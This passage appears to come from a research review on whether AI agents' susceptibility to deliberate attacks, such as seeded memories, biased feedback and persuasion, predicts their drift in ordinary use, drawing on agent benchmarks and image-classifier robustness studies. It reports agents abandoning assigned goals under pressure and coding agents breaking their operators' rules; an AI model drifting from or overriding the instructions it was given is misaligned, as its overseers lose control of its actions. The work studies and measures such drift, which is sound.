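The model partly supports the rank prediction. If one agent gives its memory twice as much weight as another, an attack will move it twice as far, and ordinary entries will also push it twice as hard. If the two agents otherwise behave alike, the attack ranks their drift correctly. But the order can reverse if their drift fades at different rates. Suppose agent C moves 4 points per seeded entry and 0.05 per ordinary one, and agent D moves half as much in both cases. If C's drift fades by 1% per entry and D's by 0.1%, C levels off at 5 points and D at 25. A buyer who chose D because it moved less under attack would get five times as much drift.

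### Growth curves that researchers have measured

If pushes add up, drift should grow in a straight line. If their effects fade over time, drift should grow more and more slowly. Temkit's study shows neither pattern over the range it covers. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, after 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier exchanges whose verdicts were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. These exchanges changed a model's most common answer in 15.3% of comparisons, and 50 exchanges had about the same effect as five.

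The shift did grow with length in some cases. It grew slightly when the earlier verdicts were evenly mixed. In a follow-up that measured the probability of a "yes" directly, Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B kept moving between five exchanges and 50, by 4 percentage points after mostly negative verdicts and 13 after mostly positive ones. The direction of the overall effect is unclear, because Temkit describes a pull towards "no" but the definition of the bias score and the measured probabilities both point towards "yes". The finding that the shift mostly doesn't grow with length holds either way.

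Temkit also let three models build up their own history by judging 21 items in one conversation, ordered from clearly good to clearly bad. The share of "no" answers climbed from 7% to 100% by about two-thirds of the way through. Temkit attributes the climb to feedback from earlier answers, but the experiment offers little evidence of that. An unbiased judge would have produced much the same climb, and the share didn't drift with position when good and bad items alternated.

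Other studies of single conversations also find early change followed by stability. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) had models answer the same question repeatedly with their earlier answers in view. The answers drifted at first and settled once enough had accumulated. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), one model's (Flash-Lite's) adherence to its constraints changed abruptly at the second turn and then stayed level.

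Growth can also begin slowly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 sample answers typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, and then measured how often it answered in character. The probability rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Their formula uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an in-character answer divided by the probability of the alternative:

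log-odds after N examples = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's starting inclination, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less. The fitted model also covers direct changes to the network's internal activity, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results that the team left out of the fitting.

On such a curve, a short test can understate the effect of a long history. With invented values of b = −5, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, five examples raise the probability from 0.7% to 2%, which looks negligible. A straight line through those two points would predict 28% after 100 examples, but the formula gives 50%. A short test could also overstate the effect of a long history, because the hundredth example adds much less to the log-odds than the first.

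Bigelow and colleagues chose examples that all pointed the same way, so their curve shows how consistent pushes accumulate, but it doesn't measure how consistent ordinary pushes are. All these studies also kept the material in the context window, and a plateau there is weak evidence about what builds up in memory over months.

### A study in which drift levelled off

The most direct case against steady accumulation comes from a 2026 workshop paper. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift over the turns of a conversation settles at a finite level. At each turn they compared the probabilities that a test model gave to possible next words with those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which served as a reference because it usually kept to the task. A standard measure of how much two such distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gave a drift score D for each turn. Their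 model is

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − correction

In this equation, the function g represents systematic change, and "correction" covers interventions such as reminding the model of its goal. If g pulls high scores down strongly enough, D settles around a fixed level. The team's formula for how fast D settles assumes such a pull, so only the experiments, not the theory, can show that drift levels off.

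In one eight-turn experiment, models had to rewrite a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal tone. Each turn included a conflicting request, such as one for a personal anecdote. In the other experiment, models played customers in τ-bench, a set of simulated shopping and airline tasks, and had to keep to a given goal and personality. Divergence fluctuated in both experiments but didn't keep growing. In τ-bench, reminders at the fourth and seventh turns cut average divergence by 6% to 12%.

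To estimate where drift settles, the team fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + bD(t)

A negative slope b means that high scores tend to fall, and the change is zero at −a/b. On the rewriting task, this level was 1.8 for GPT-4.1, 14.8 for Llama-3.1-70B and 20.4 for Llama-3.1-8B. Reminders lowered it to 0.6 for GPT-4.1 and 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. They raised it to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

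The negative slopes are weaker evidence than they look, because they would also appear if nothing carried over between turns. If each score were a fixed level plus fresh noise, an unusually high score would usually be followed by a lower one, simply because high scores are unusual. The fitted slope would be about −1, and the line would explain about half the variation in the changes. Without reminders, the slope was −0.96 for GPT-4.1 and −1.05 for the 70B model, and the line explained 49% of the variation for both. These results therefore can't show whether drift accumulated and then faded or never accumulated at all.

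Slow accumulation would also be very hard to detect with this design. Fading of 1% per step would give a slope of −0.01, and an eight-turn conversation has only seven changes to estimate it from.

Dongre and colleagues study context drift, the loss of relevant information during a conversation. They distinguish it from deviation in a model's policies or values, which they don't claim to have measured, and they leave the link between the two to future work. Their score compares a model with GPT-4.1 rather than with its own starting state. The study is evidence against the idea that every conversation decays as it gets longer, but it has little bearing on an agent whose notes build up over hundreds of sessions.

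### Memory that changes during the test

Two benchmarks from 2026 let the agent's memory change during the test. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) put agents through 24-turn conversations about everyday tasks and scored the resulting edits to the agents' stored files for weaker permission checks, wider use of tools and more unchecked autonomy. They then repeated each conversation with one hostile instruction inserted. With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the routine conversations scored 5.47 on average, and the versions with an attack scored between 5.03 and 5.96, depending on the type of attack.

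So the attack added little to what the routine conversation had already done. The comparison doesn't show how strong the attack would have been alone. A language model wrote the conversations, which were built around scenarios such as the erosion of confirmation. Xu and colleagues reset the agent after every run, so their scores show what one conversation can do but not whether another hundred would add to it.

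*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, April 2026) carries an agent's memory through three related requests. Each case starts with a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries, and the software adds each of the agent's responses to the memory before the next request. The benchmark has 108 question cases in fields such as health and finance, and 83 workflow cases in which the agent uses tools such as email.

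In half the runs, a language model also played a biased user who praised risky shortcuts and complained about careful answers that required time or effort. In the terms used above, this user supplies a mean push and rewards the agent for following it. For instance, an agent praised for suggesting coffee for a headache might end up recommending far too much coffee.

A response failed if it showed the risky behaviour that the case was testing for. DeepSeek-V3.2's workflow failures rose from 75.9% in the first round to 84.3% in the third without the biased user, and from 73.5% to 94.0% with one. Averages over all nine models show a similar difference:

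| Average failure rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no feedback | 76% | 78% | 75% |
| Questions, biased feedback | 76% | 84% | 86% |
| Workflows, no feedback | 76% | 82% | 84% |
| Workflows, biased feedback | 75% | 86% | 90% |

On the questions, the agent got worse with feedback from the biased user, but not from keeping its own responses in memory alone. Without feedback, the failure rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B even fell, from 84.2% to 79.6%. This suggests that accumulation depends more on a consistent push than on the growth of memory.

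The third workflow round seems to have been harder than the first, so the rise in workflow failures between them is a poor measure of accumulation. Qwen3-Next-80B's failures rose from 77.1% to 88.0% without memory, and only slightly more, from 77.1% to 89.2%, with memory and biased feedback. The gap between runs with and without feedback is a better measure. For DeepSeek-V3.2, that gap was almost ten points in the third round.

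Failure was already so common in the first round that it had little room to grow. In another condition, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5 safety instructions and tools for checking and correcting its memory, and it failed only 16% of the questions in the first round. Failures then rose to 22% by the third round without feedback and to 46% with it. With feedback, most of the increase came in round two, when failures rose from 16% to 44%. This pattern could be the start of a plateau or reflect differences between the questions.

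The misleading entries and the biased user were both deliberate, so even this result concerns induced drift. Three rounds are far too few to estimate how quickly drift fades. With a mean push of 0.05 points, three entries produce about 0.15 points of drift whether 1% or 0.1% of the accumulated drift fades at each step. After 1,000 entries, the total is 5 points if 1% fades at each step and 32 points if 0.1% does.

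## What image classifiers showed about adversarial and natural robustness

Researchers have tested on a large scale whether resistance to attack predicts resistance to ordinary change in image classifiers. These are programs that assign a label such as "teapot" to a picture. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2023, and the models are old, but no comparison of AI agents seems to be nearly as large.

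An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered to make a classifier misclassify it, usually so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. A natural distribution shift is a difference between the images a classifier learned from and the unaltered images it later classifies, which may show unfamiliar rooms or be taken from unfamiliar angles.

### Random noise and the nearest error

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) make the best case for a link. They treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each colour value of each pixel. A boundary in that space separates the points that the classifier labels correctly from those it gets wrong.

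Suppose the boundary is flat, and add random noise to the image by drawing a number for each colour value from a bell curve with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part also has a standard deviation of s, however many pixels the image has. So if a share e of the noisy copies end up on the wrong side, the distance from the original image to the nearest error must be

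d = −s × Φ⁻¹(e)

Here Φ⁻¹(e), the inverse normal, is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction e of the area under the curve to its left. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so with s = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away.

The noise is much longer than that, because it spreads over every dimension. Its typical length is s√n, which is about 39 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. An attacker who changes the image only in the one direction that matters can therefore cause an error with a change roughly 170 times shorter. For classifiers like this, the rank prediction is exactly right, and a classifier whose nearest error is further away makes fewer mistakes under noise.

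Ford and colleagues found that many real classifiers behave as if their boundaries were flat, though they aren't. They tested models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures. For each test image, they looked for the amount of noise that made the model wrong 1% of the time, and searched for the nearest image that the model misclassified. Most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts.

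They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a share e of an image's noisy copies are errors, at least half of those copies lie within distance d of an error. The theorem also limits the error rate for a given distance. If at least half the noisy copies are 0.3 or more from any error, and s = 0.1, noise causes errors at most about 0.13% of the time. In practice, the measured distance is only as reliable as the search for errors.

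The link could also be used to check defences. Several published defences had seemed to resist attacks only because they made the attacker's search fail. None of them reduced errors under random noise, so a quick noise test would have revealed this. A similar test might work for agents. If an agent resists every seeded memory but drifts when it reads a random sample of ordinary notes, the attack was probably weak.

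Later work supports the link between resistance to attack and resistance to random noise, at least in one direction. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models trained in 13 ways. Adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it, usually improved resistance to random noise as well. Training aimed at random noise did less to protect models from attack.

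### Why the link needs noise without a direction

The formula assumes that the noise is equally likely to point in any direction. In the example above, suppose that every noisy copy also moves 0.23 towards the boundary. The error rate then rises from 1% to 50%, even though the original image is still the same distance from its nearest error and the extra movement is tiny compared with the noise. If the copies move 0.23 away from the boundary, the rate falls to about two in a million.

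Many natural changes have a direction. Fog, for example, reduces contrast across a whole picture. When Ford and colleagues tested severe loss of contrast, their adversarially trained model got 55% of images right and the ordinary model got 86%, even though the adversarially trained model was better at resisting attacks and noise. If a team's habits push all of an agent's notes the same way, the effect is more like fog than random noise.

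### Natural shifts

A year later, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test on natural shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to reproduce the original test, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

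They first had to deal with the fact that a better classifier tends to do better on everything. Among models with ordinary training, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. They therefore fitted a line to those models and measured how far each of the others lay above or below it. They called this gap effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted images − accuracy that the line predicts

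Suppose models scoring 75% on the standard test usually score 63% on the shifted one. A model that scores 75% and then 66% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

A model can gain effective robustness and still become less accurate on shifted images. Suppose a defence lowers a model's standard score to 60%, for which the line predicts a shifted score of 47%. If the defended model scores 50% on the shifted images, it again has 3 points of effective robustness, but the original model scored 63% on the same images. The team therefore also measured relative robustness, which is the defended model's shifted accuracy minus the original model's, or −13 points in this example.

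Resistance to attack was a poor predictor of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues report correlations of −0.05 on ImageNetV2, −0.26 on ObjectNet, and 0.30 and 0.36 on still frames from two video collections.

Adversarially trained models did better when the natural shift looked more like an attack. In one test, a classifier saw up to 20 similar frames from around the same moment of a video and failed if it got any of them wrong. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. But those built on ResNet-50, a common classifier design, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the first collection's frames and 0.7 points less accurate on the second's than the undefended model they came from, so the undefended model would usually have been the better choice for video.

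Paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects were a clearer exception. One adversarially trained model had 22.7 points of effective robustness on these and scored 5.7 points higher than the original model.

### How resisting attacks can make a model worse

Adversarial training can make a classifier rely more on misleading cues, according to *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022). A classifier might recognise a water bird partly from the water behind it, although the background is a less reliable cue than the bird. An attacker can change the image only by a limited amount. If the classifier uses only the bird, the attacker can concentrate all of that change on the bird. If it also uses the background, the attacker has to split the change between the two, so adversarial training rewards the classifier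 for using the background. The classifier is then more likely to misidentify a water bird on land.

This reasoning applies when the budget limits the total size of the change. If the budget limits only the change to each colour value, the attacker can alter the background without reducing the changes allowed elsewhere. In that case, training in the team's simple mathematical model increases reliance on the background only if the background features are larger in scale than the main ones.

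Experiments with 20 adversarially trained models mostly agreed. In one, Moayeri and colleagues pasted objects onto backgrounds from the same class and onto random backgrounds, then compared the models' accuracy. With random backgrounds, an ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and one trained against strong attacks lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten models trained against attacks with a limit on the total change to an image lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, but only five of the ten trained with a limit on the change to each colour value did.

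Developers who train agents to resist seeded memories might have a similar problem. An agent could learn to distrust notes that look like an attack and to trust anything that looks routine. It would then score well on tests that use seeded memories, but the routine notes that cause natural drift would influence it as much as before. This is speculation, but a tester could check it by comparing the agent's response to ordinary notes before and after training.

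### Right within a group, wrong between groups

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, tested 55 models and published each model's scores. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on most natural shifts but raised it on changes of artistic style. The table shows accuracy for an older design, ResNet-50, and a newer one, ConvNeXt-L.

| Model and training | Standard test | ObjectNet | Artistic renditions |
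|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 75.9% | 17.9% | 35.4% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 66.1% | 9.1% | 40.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ordinary | 84.3% | 27.1% | 53.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, adversarial | 78.1% | 17.7% | 59.4% |

The full results include seven convolutional networks that the team trained adversarially. Accuracy under attack ranks these seven in the same order as accuracy on ObjectNet, from ResNet-50 at the bottom to ConvNeXt-L at the top. But accuracy on the standard test gives the same order, so the attack adds no information about rank. The attack and ObjectNet rankings also stop matching once ordinary models are included. The ordinary ResNet-50 is much easier to attack than the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, yet it did slightly better on ObjectNet.

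A measured worst case can fail badly as a bound, as it did for the same ConvNeXt-L. An attack that could change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255 cut accuracy from 78.8% to 60.1%. On ObjectNet, with no attacker, accuracy was 17.7%. This doesn't contradict the formal bound, because the attack budget didn't cover natural changes such as turning a chair around or moving it to another room.

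### What later work changed

Natural robustness can also improve without a matching improvement against attacks. The best-known case is CLIP, a classifier that OpenAI trained on images paired with text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that CLIP shrank the gap between accuracy on standard images and accuracy on naturally shifted ones by up to 75%. But *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP generally did no better than standard models on adversarial or artificially altered images. Its advantage on natural shifts seems to come from the kind of data it was trained on. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules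 out the amount of data as the cause.

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked 706 models on both ordinary and shifted images. For most shifts, a model's accuracy under attack on ordinary images predicted its accuracy under attack on shifted images very well, though accuracy on the shifted images was usually much lower. By analogy, an agent that resists seeded memories in one kind of work may also resist them in another, but this is not direct evidence of how it behaves when nobody attacks it.

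More recent theory qualifies the finding about misleading cues. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied simple classifiers on artificial data. They found that adversarial training can reduce reliance on such a cue when the cue is only moderately common in the data, or when the feature that matters is easy to learn. In many other cases, the trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness remained. So adversarial training probably improves natural robustness in some cases and harms it in others.

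### What carries over to agents

Researchers who test the rank prediction on agents should control for baseline ability. A weak agent that often misreads its instructions may change more answers than a strong one, both under attack and in ordinary use. The two kinds of drift would be correlated across agents even if neither helped to predict the other among equally able agents. Differences in model size alone could produce this correlation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in model size went with a fall of about 13 percentage points in errors caused by altered images.

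To apply effective robustness to agents, researchers would need to measure each agent's ability on ordinary tasks, its drift under attack and its drift in ordinary use. They could fit a line that predicts ordinary drift from ability, and then check whether drift under attack predicts the ordinary drift that ability doesn't explain. They would also need real records of ordinary use. Random or artificial notes may be a poor substitute, because Taori and colleagues found that average accuracy on artificially corrupted images was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24).

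The analogy has serious limits. These classifiers keep no memory, so the pictures they have already judged don't affect the next answer. The experiments therefore couldn't detect small effects that add up, fade or influence later inputs. They also measured mistakes rather than drift, since a classifier doesn't change when it fails on ObjectNet.

Susceptibility might also predict natural drift better in agents than these results suggest, if the attacks are limited to plausible notes. A camera would almost never produce the pixel pattern in an adversarial image, but a seeded memory can be a sentence that a real user might have written. Attacks of this kind therefore have much more in common with ordinary use.

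## Experiments that expose the same models to deliberate and ordinary influence

A few experiments have exposed a handful of language models to both deliberate and ordinary influence, or something close to both, and they give preliminary evidence on the rank prediction. Almost all of them kept the influencing text in the context window, so the changes may not have lasted.

### Persuasion and reading

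Geng and colleagues provide the closest match. They tested activities besides debate, some of which were also attempts to change the model. In the persuasion condition, one model had ten rounds to talk another out of its position on a moral dilemma or a borderline safety request, using an assigned technique such as supplying facts or appealing to empathy.

Other activities were closer to ordinary use. In the reading condition, the model summarised a political text, such as Karl Marx's *Capital* or Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France*. In the research condition, it looked the same text up online and summarised what it found. The questions before and after covered 51 political issues, such as gun control and rent control.

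Four models went through both kinds of activity. The table shows the share of their stated beliefs that changed, with persuasion by supplying facts.

| Model | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |

Persuasion shifted every model, and changed its behaviour, more than reading or research did. But the models' order of susceptibility varied with the type of influence. GPT-5 was by far the easiest to persuade, while Claude-4-Sonnet shifted most after reading, and GPT-5 shifted least after research.

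Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For persuasion and reading, the squared rank differences are 1, 1, 4 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. For persuasion and research, ρ is −0.4. For behaviour, persuasion has a correlation of 0 with both reading and research.

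Four models are too few to conclude anything from these numbers. Of the 24 ways to order four models, nine would give a correlation of 0.4 or more, so chance alone would produce a correlation that high 37.5% of the time. The result also depends on how the persuader argued. When the persuader appealed to social norms instead of supplying facts, Claude-4-Sonnet changed 22.4% of its stated beliefs and GPT-OSS-120B changed 23.9%. This small difference reverses the order of the two models, which is enough to change the correlation with reading from 0.4 to −0.2.

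The conditions also differed in topic, since persuasion was about moral dilemmas and safety requests, while reading was about politics. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), which tested persuasion on six models in three domains, reports that susceptibility was highly uneven across domains, so a model's susceptibility rank may differ between dilemmas and politics. Geng and colleagues also used different dilemmas for the open models than for the closed ones, and paired each model with one from another family. Claude-4-Sonnet often refused the safety requests, which made it more likely to convince its partner that a request was harmful. GPT-5's high score could partly reflect its partner.

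Debate and persuasion ranked the four models in the same order by how much their behaviour changed. Reading and research also agreed with each other, but their ranking was unrelated to the first. Arguments and documents may exploit different weaknesses, but the difference could also arise because each pair of activities used its own set of questions.

Some evidence suggests that reading affects a model's beliefs differently from argument. Geng and colleagues replaced the sentences closest in meaning to each political question with a placeholder. This had no consistent effect on how far beliefs shifted, and showing a model only those sentences didn't reliably reproduce the shift. The general slant of a text therefore seems to matter more than what it says about the specific issue, whereas a persuader argues about the issue itself.

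### Averages and worst cases

The bound concerns worst cases, so the table's averages don't establish it, even though persuasion moved every model more than reading did. Some books had much larger effects than others. Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* changed 43.2% of Claude-4-Sonnet's stated beliefs and Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind* changed 41.2%, while the most effective of the five persuasion techniques changed 29.3%.

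A summary task therefore moved this model's stated beliefs further than any deliberate attempt did. Persuasion might have done better on the political questions, which the persuasion condition didn't include. The persuaders also worked from short prompts, and nobody searched for the most effective arguments. Persuasion had the larger effect on behaviour. Every persuasion technique changed at least 36.7% of Claude-4-Sonnet's choices, while no book changed more than 28.2%.

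Scruton was trying to persuade his readers, but he wasn't targeting this agent. Agents read a lot of material written to change minds in their ordinary work, and they will take it in even though nobody aimed it at them.

Geng and colleagues varied how much four closed models read, giving them 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens (words or word fragments) from two conservative and two progressive works. With the conservative works, more reading generally led to larger shifts, which were still growing at 80,000 tokens. With the progressive works, a shift usually appeared early or not at all. The models started out leaning progressive, so they had less room to move that way.

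When the team varied the number of persuasion rounds from two to ten, the models' stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing. A two-round test would therefore miss much of the change in these models' behaviour, even though it would catch most of the change in their stated beliefs.

### How many models a ranking needs

Statisticians plan studies of correlations with Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into artanh(r). In a sample of n models, the random error of the converted value is about 1/√(n − 3). The number of models needed is therefore roughly

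n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(r))² + 3

Here 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation. For a true correlation of 0.5, artanh(r) is 0.549 and n is about 29. For a true correlation of 0.3, n is about 85. Rank correlations need a slightly larger n.

These figures assume that each model's susceptibility and drift are measured without noise. If each test's scores correlated at only 0.7 when it was repeated on the same models, a true correlation of 0.5 between susceptibility and drift would look like 0.35, and the study would need about 62 models. Models from one developer also tend to resemble each other, so ten versions of Claude would provide less evidence than ten unrelated models.

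The experiments described below test too few models to establish a ranking, but they can find individual agents that resist deliberate pressure and then drift for another reason, or the reverse.

### An agent's own record can matter more than an adversary

Arike and colleagues studied goal drift, rather than value drift, in a simulation where a language model manages a fund's portfolio. The model's standing instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each available stock suits either this goal or the competing goal of maximising profit, so each purchase shows which goal the model is following.

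In one condition, an adversary tried to make the agent abandon its goal. The agent received emails from dissatisfied investors, news of more successful competitors and distracting technical questions. Once it began to abandon the goal, it also received articles praising its new strategy. The adversary never explicitly told it to change its goal.

Another condition, called goal switching, had no adversary. The instructions told the agent to pursue profit first, as a means to an end, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. By then the agent had a long record of buying profitable stocks, which the researchers could make longer or shorter.

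They scored drift by comparing the agent with an undisturbed run. If the agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks when undisturbed and 60% in the test, its score was 0.2. In goal switching, they also scored the agent's failure to sell the stocks it had bought earlier.

The adversary was effective when the instructions simply stated the goal, with drift scores of 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. Adding an emphatic instruction to ignore the competing goal nearly eliminated this drift. But three of the four models still drifted substantially in goal switching, where the instructions were equally emphatic. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did so after only 16 steps of pursuing profit.

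The result under pressure was not an upper limit on drift for those three models. Part of the difference comes from the additional score for failing to sell, which accounted for most of the drift in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. But an agent that keeps the wrong stocks has still departed from its goal, and the pressure test did not predict this.

The models' ranking also changed. When the instructions plainly stated a profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o yielded most, scoring above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. In goal switching, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted least of the four, and its purchases stayed on target even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. The two conditions used different goals and instructions, so this isn't a clean reversal, but this early result counts against the rank prediction.

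Arike and colleagues investigated why a long record has this effect. When they replaced the record with one long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so length alone wasn't the cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier responses. The team calls the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

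Copying would explain why pressure and goal switching give such different results. An agent that copies its own past behaviour is hard to push off course if it started well, because each purchase that serves its original goal becomes another example to follow. Copying also makes the agent slow to change when its task requires it. Copying would then make an agent both more resistant to attack and more prone to natural drift.

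### Newer models and inherited records

The four models in that study are old. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer ones, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and Anthropic's Claude-Sonnet-4.5. They tested the last two both with and without extended reasoning. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of these models drifted during 30 steps of pressure.

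The team then let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted. Each newer model took over from there for another ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini-2.5-Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. With extended reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 usually identified the correct goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

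The newer models all scored about zero on the pressure test, so that test alone could not rank them, yet they differed considerably once they inherited a bad record. A failed attack also doesn't set an upper limit on how far a model might drift. A susceptibility test has to be strong enough to separate the agents before it can be used to predict anything else about them.

A model could realistically inherit another model's record, because a company that replaces the model behind its agent will usually want to keep the agent's files and history. But in this experiment, hostile messages had caused GPT-4o-mini to drift in the first place, and they continued after the handover. The result shows that an inherited record can make a resistant model give way under pressure, but not that the model would drift without pressure.

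A goal-switching version is closer to ordinary use because it changes the task instead of using hostile messages. GPT-4o-mini pursued a temporary goal of cutting emissions for 32 steps, then spent ten more steps without properly returning to the goal of profit. When the newer models took over, most recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old environmental stocks. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps, and the only one that resisted across all the trading tests.

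Menon and colleagues also tried a much simpler test of susceptibility. They gave the agent one goal in its standing instructions and the opposite goal in a user's message, with no other pressure. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the standing instructions, which matches their behaviour elsewhere. Qwen3-235B followed them next most often, but it was among the models most prone to inherited drift. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user, although they resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several other tests. The team concludes that obedience to standing instructions poorly predicts resistance to drift.

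Inherited drift also depended heavily on the setting. In a simulated emergency department, agents had instructions to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and drift meant starting to treat patients by need instead. The pressure came from patient deaths and messages from administrators who wanted the sickest treated first. Under pressure alone, the standard Gemini-2.5-Flash and the reasoning version of Claude-Sonnet-4.5 were the least resistant of the newer models. After a handover from GPT-4o-mini under pressure, both recovered, and only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. So the models that gave way to direct pressure weren't the ones that continued inherited drift. Each result rests on only five runs per model.

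### Coding agents with and without pressure

A fair comparison of deliberate and ordinary influence should hold the task, instructions and scoring fixed and change only whether an adversary is present. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* does this. Saebo and colleagues gave three coding agents a rule, such as exporting user records without anonymising them, and then 12 programming requests in random order. In half the experiments, they added code comments with arguments against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about regulators. They ran each combination ten times.

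Pressure had its clearest effect on the rule against anonymising. GPT-5 mini never broke the rule without pressure but broke it almost every time under pressure, and Haiku 4.5 showed a similar contrast. Both agents were highly susceptible to pressure but hardly drifted without it over 12 requests.

Another rule required the agents to write passwords directly into the code, which is convenient but insecure. Under pressure, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke this rule increasingly often as the requests went on. Without pressure, violations rose over time in GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1. Someone predicting drift from which agents gave way to argument would therefore have been right about GPT-5 mini, but would have wrongly expected drift in Haiku 4.5 and missed it in Grok Code Fast 1.

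The agents may have broken the rule without pressure because they lost track of it. The main scoring method detected these violations by searching the code for fixed patterns, such as the required password, but a second method, which used a language model to look for deliberate violations, didn't confirm them. If the agents did lose track of the rule, the experiment compares a change in priorities under pressure with a lapse of attention in ordinary use, and there is little reason to expect one to predict the other.

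Susceptibility also varied within the same agent. Haiku 4.5 gave way to arguments for privacy but rarely broke a rule that favoured speed over security checks, even under pressure. GPT-5 mini broke that rule in every run by the ninth request. If an agent's rank changes from one pair of values to the next, a single susceptibility score leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know.

### A shared direction inside the model

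The experiments so far compare only behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of three open models and provides the best evidence that deliberate attacks and ordinary conversations can move a model in the same way.

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. One can think of each list as a point in a high-dimensional space, and of a consistent difference between the lists for two kinds of text as a direction in that space. The team wanted to find the direction that separates the model's usual helpful-assistant character from other characters it can play.

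To find the Assistant Axis, researchers had each model answer 240 questions in the role of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a hermit or a ghost, and also as itself, the assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and for the assistant. The axis is the assistant's average minus the average over the characters. A model's position on it shows how closely its current activity resembles its usual character. The models were Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, none of them at the frontier.

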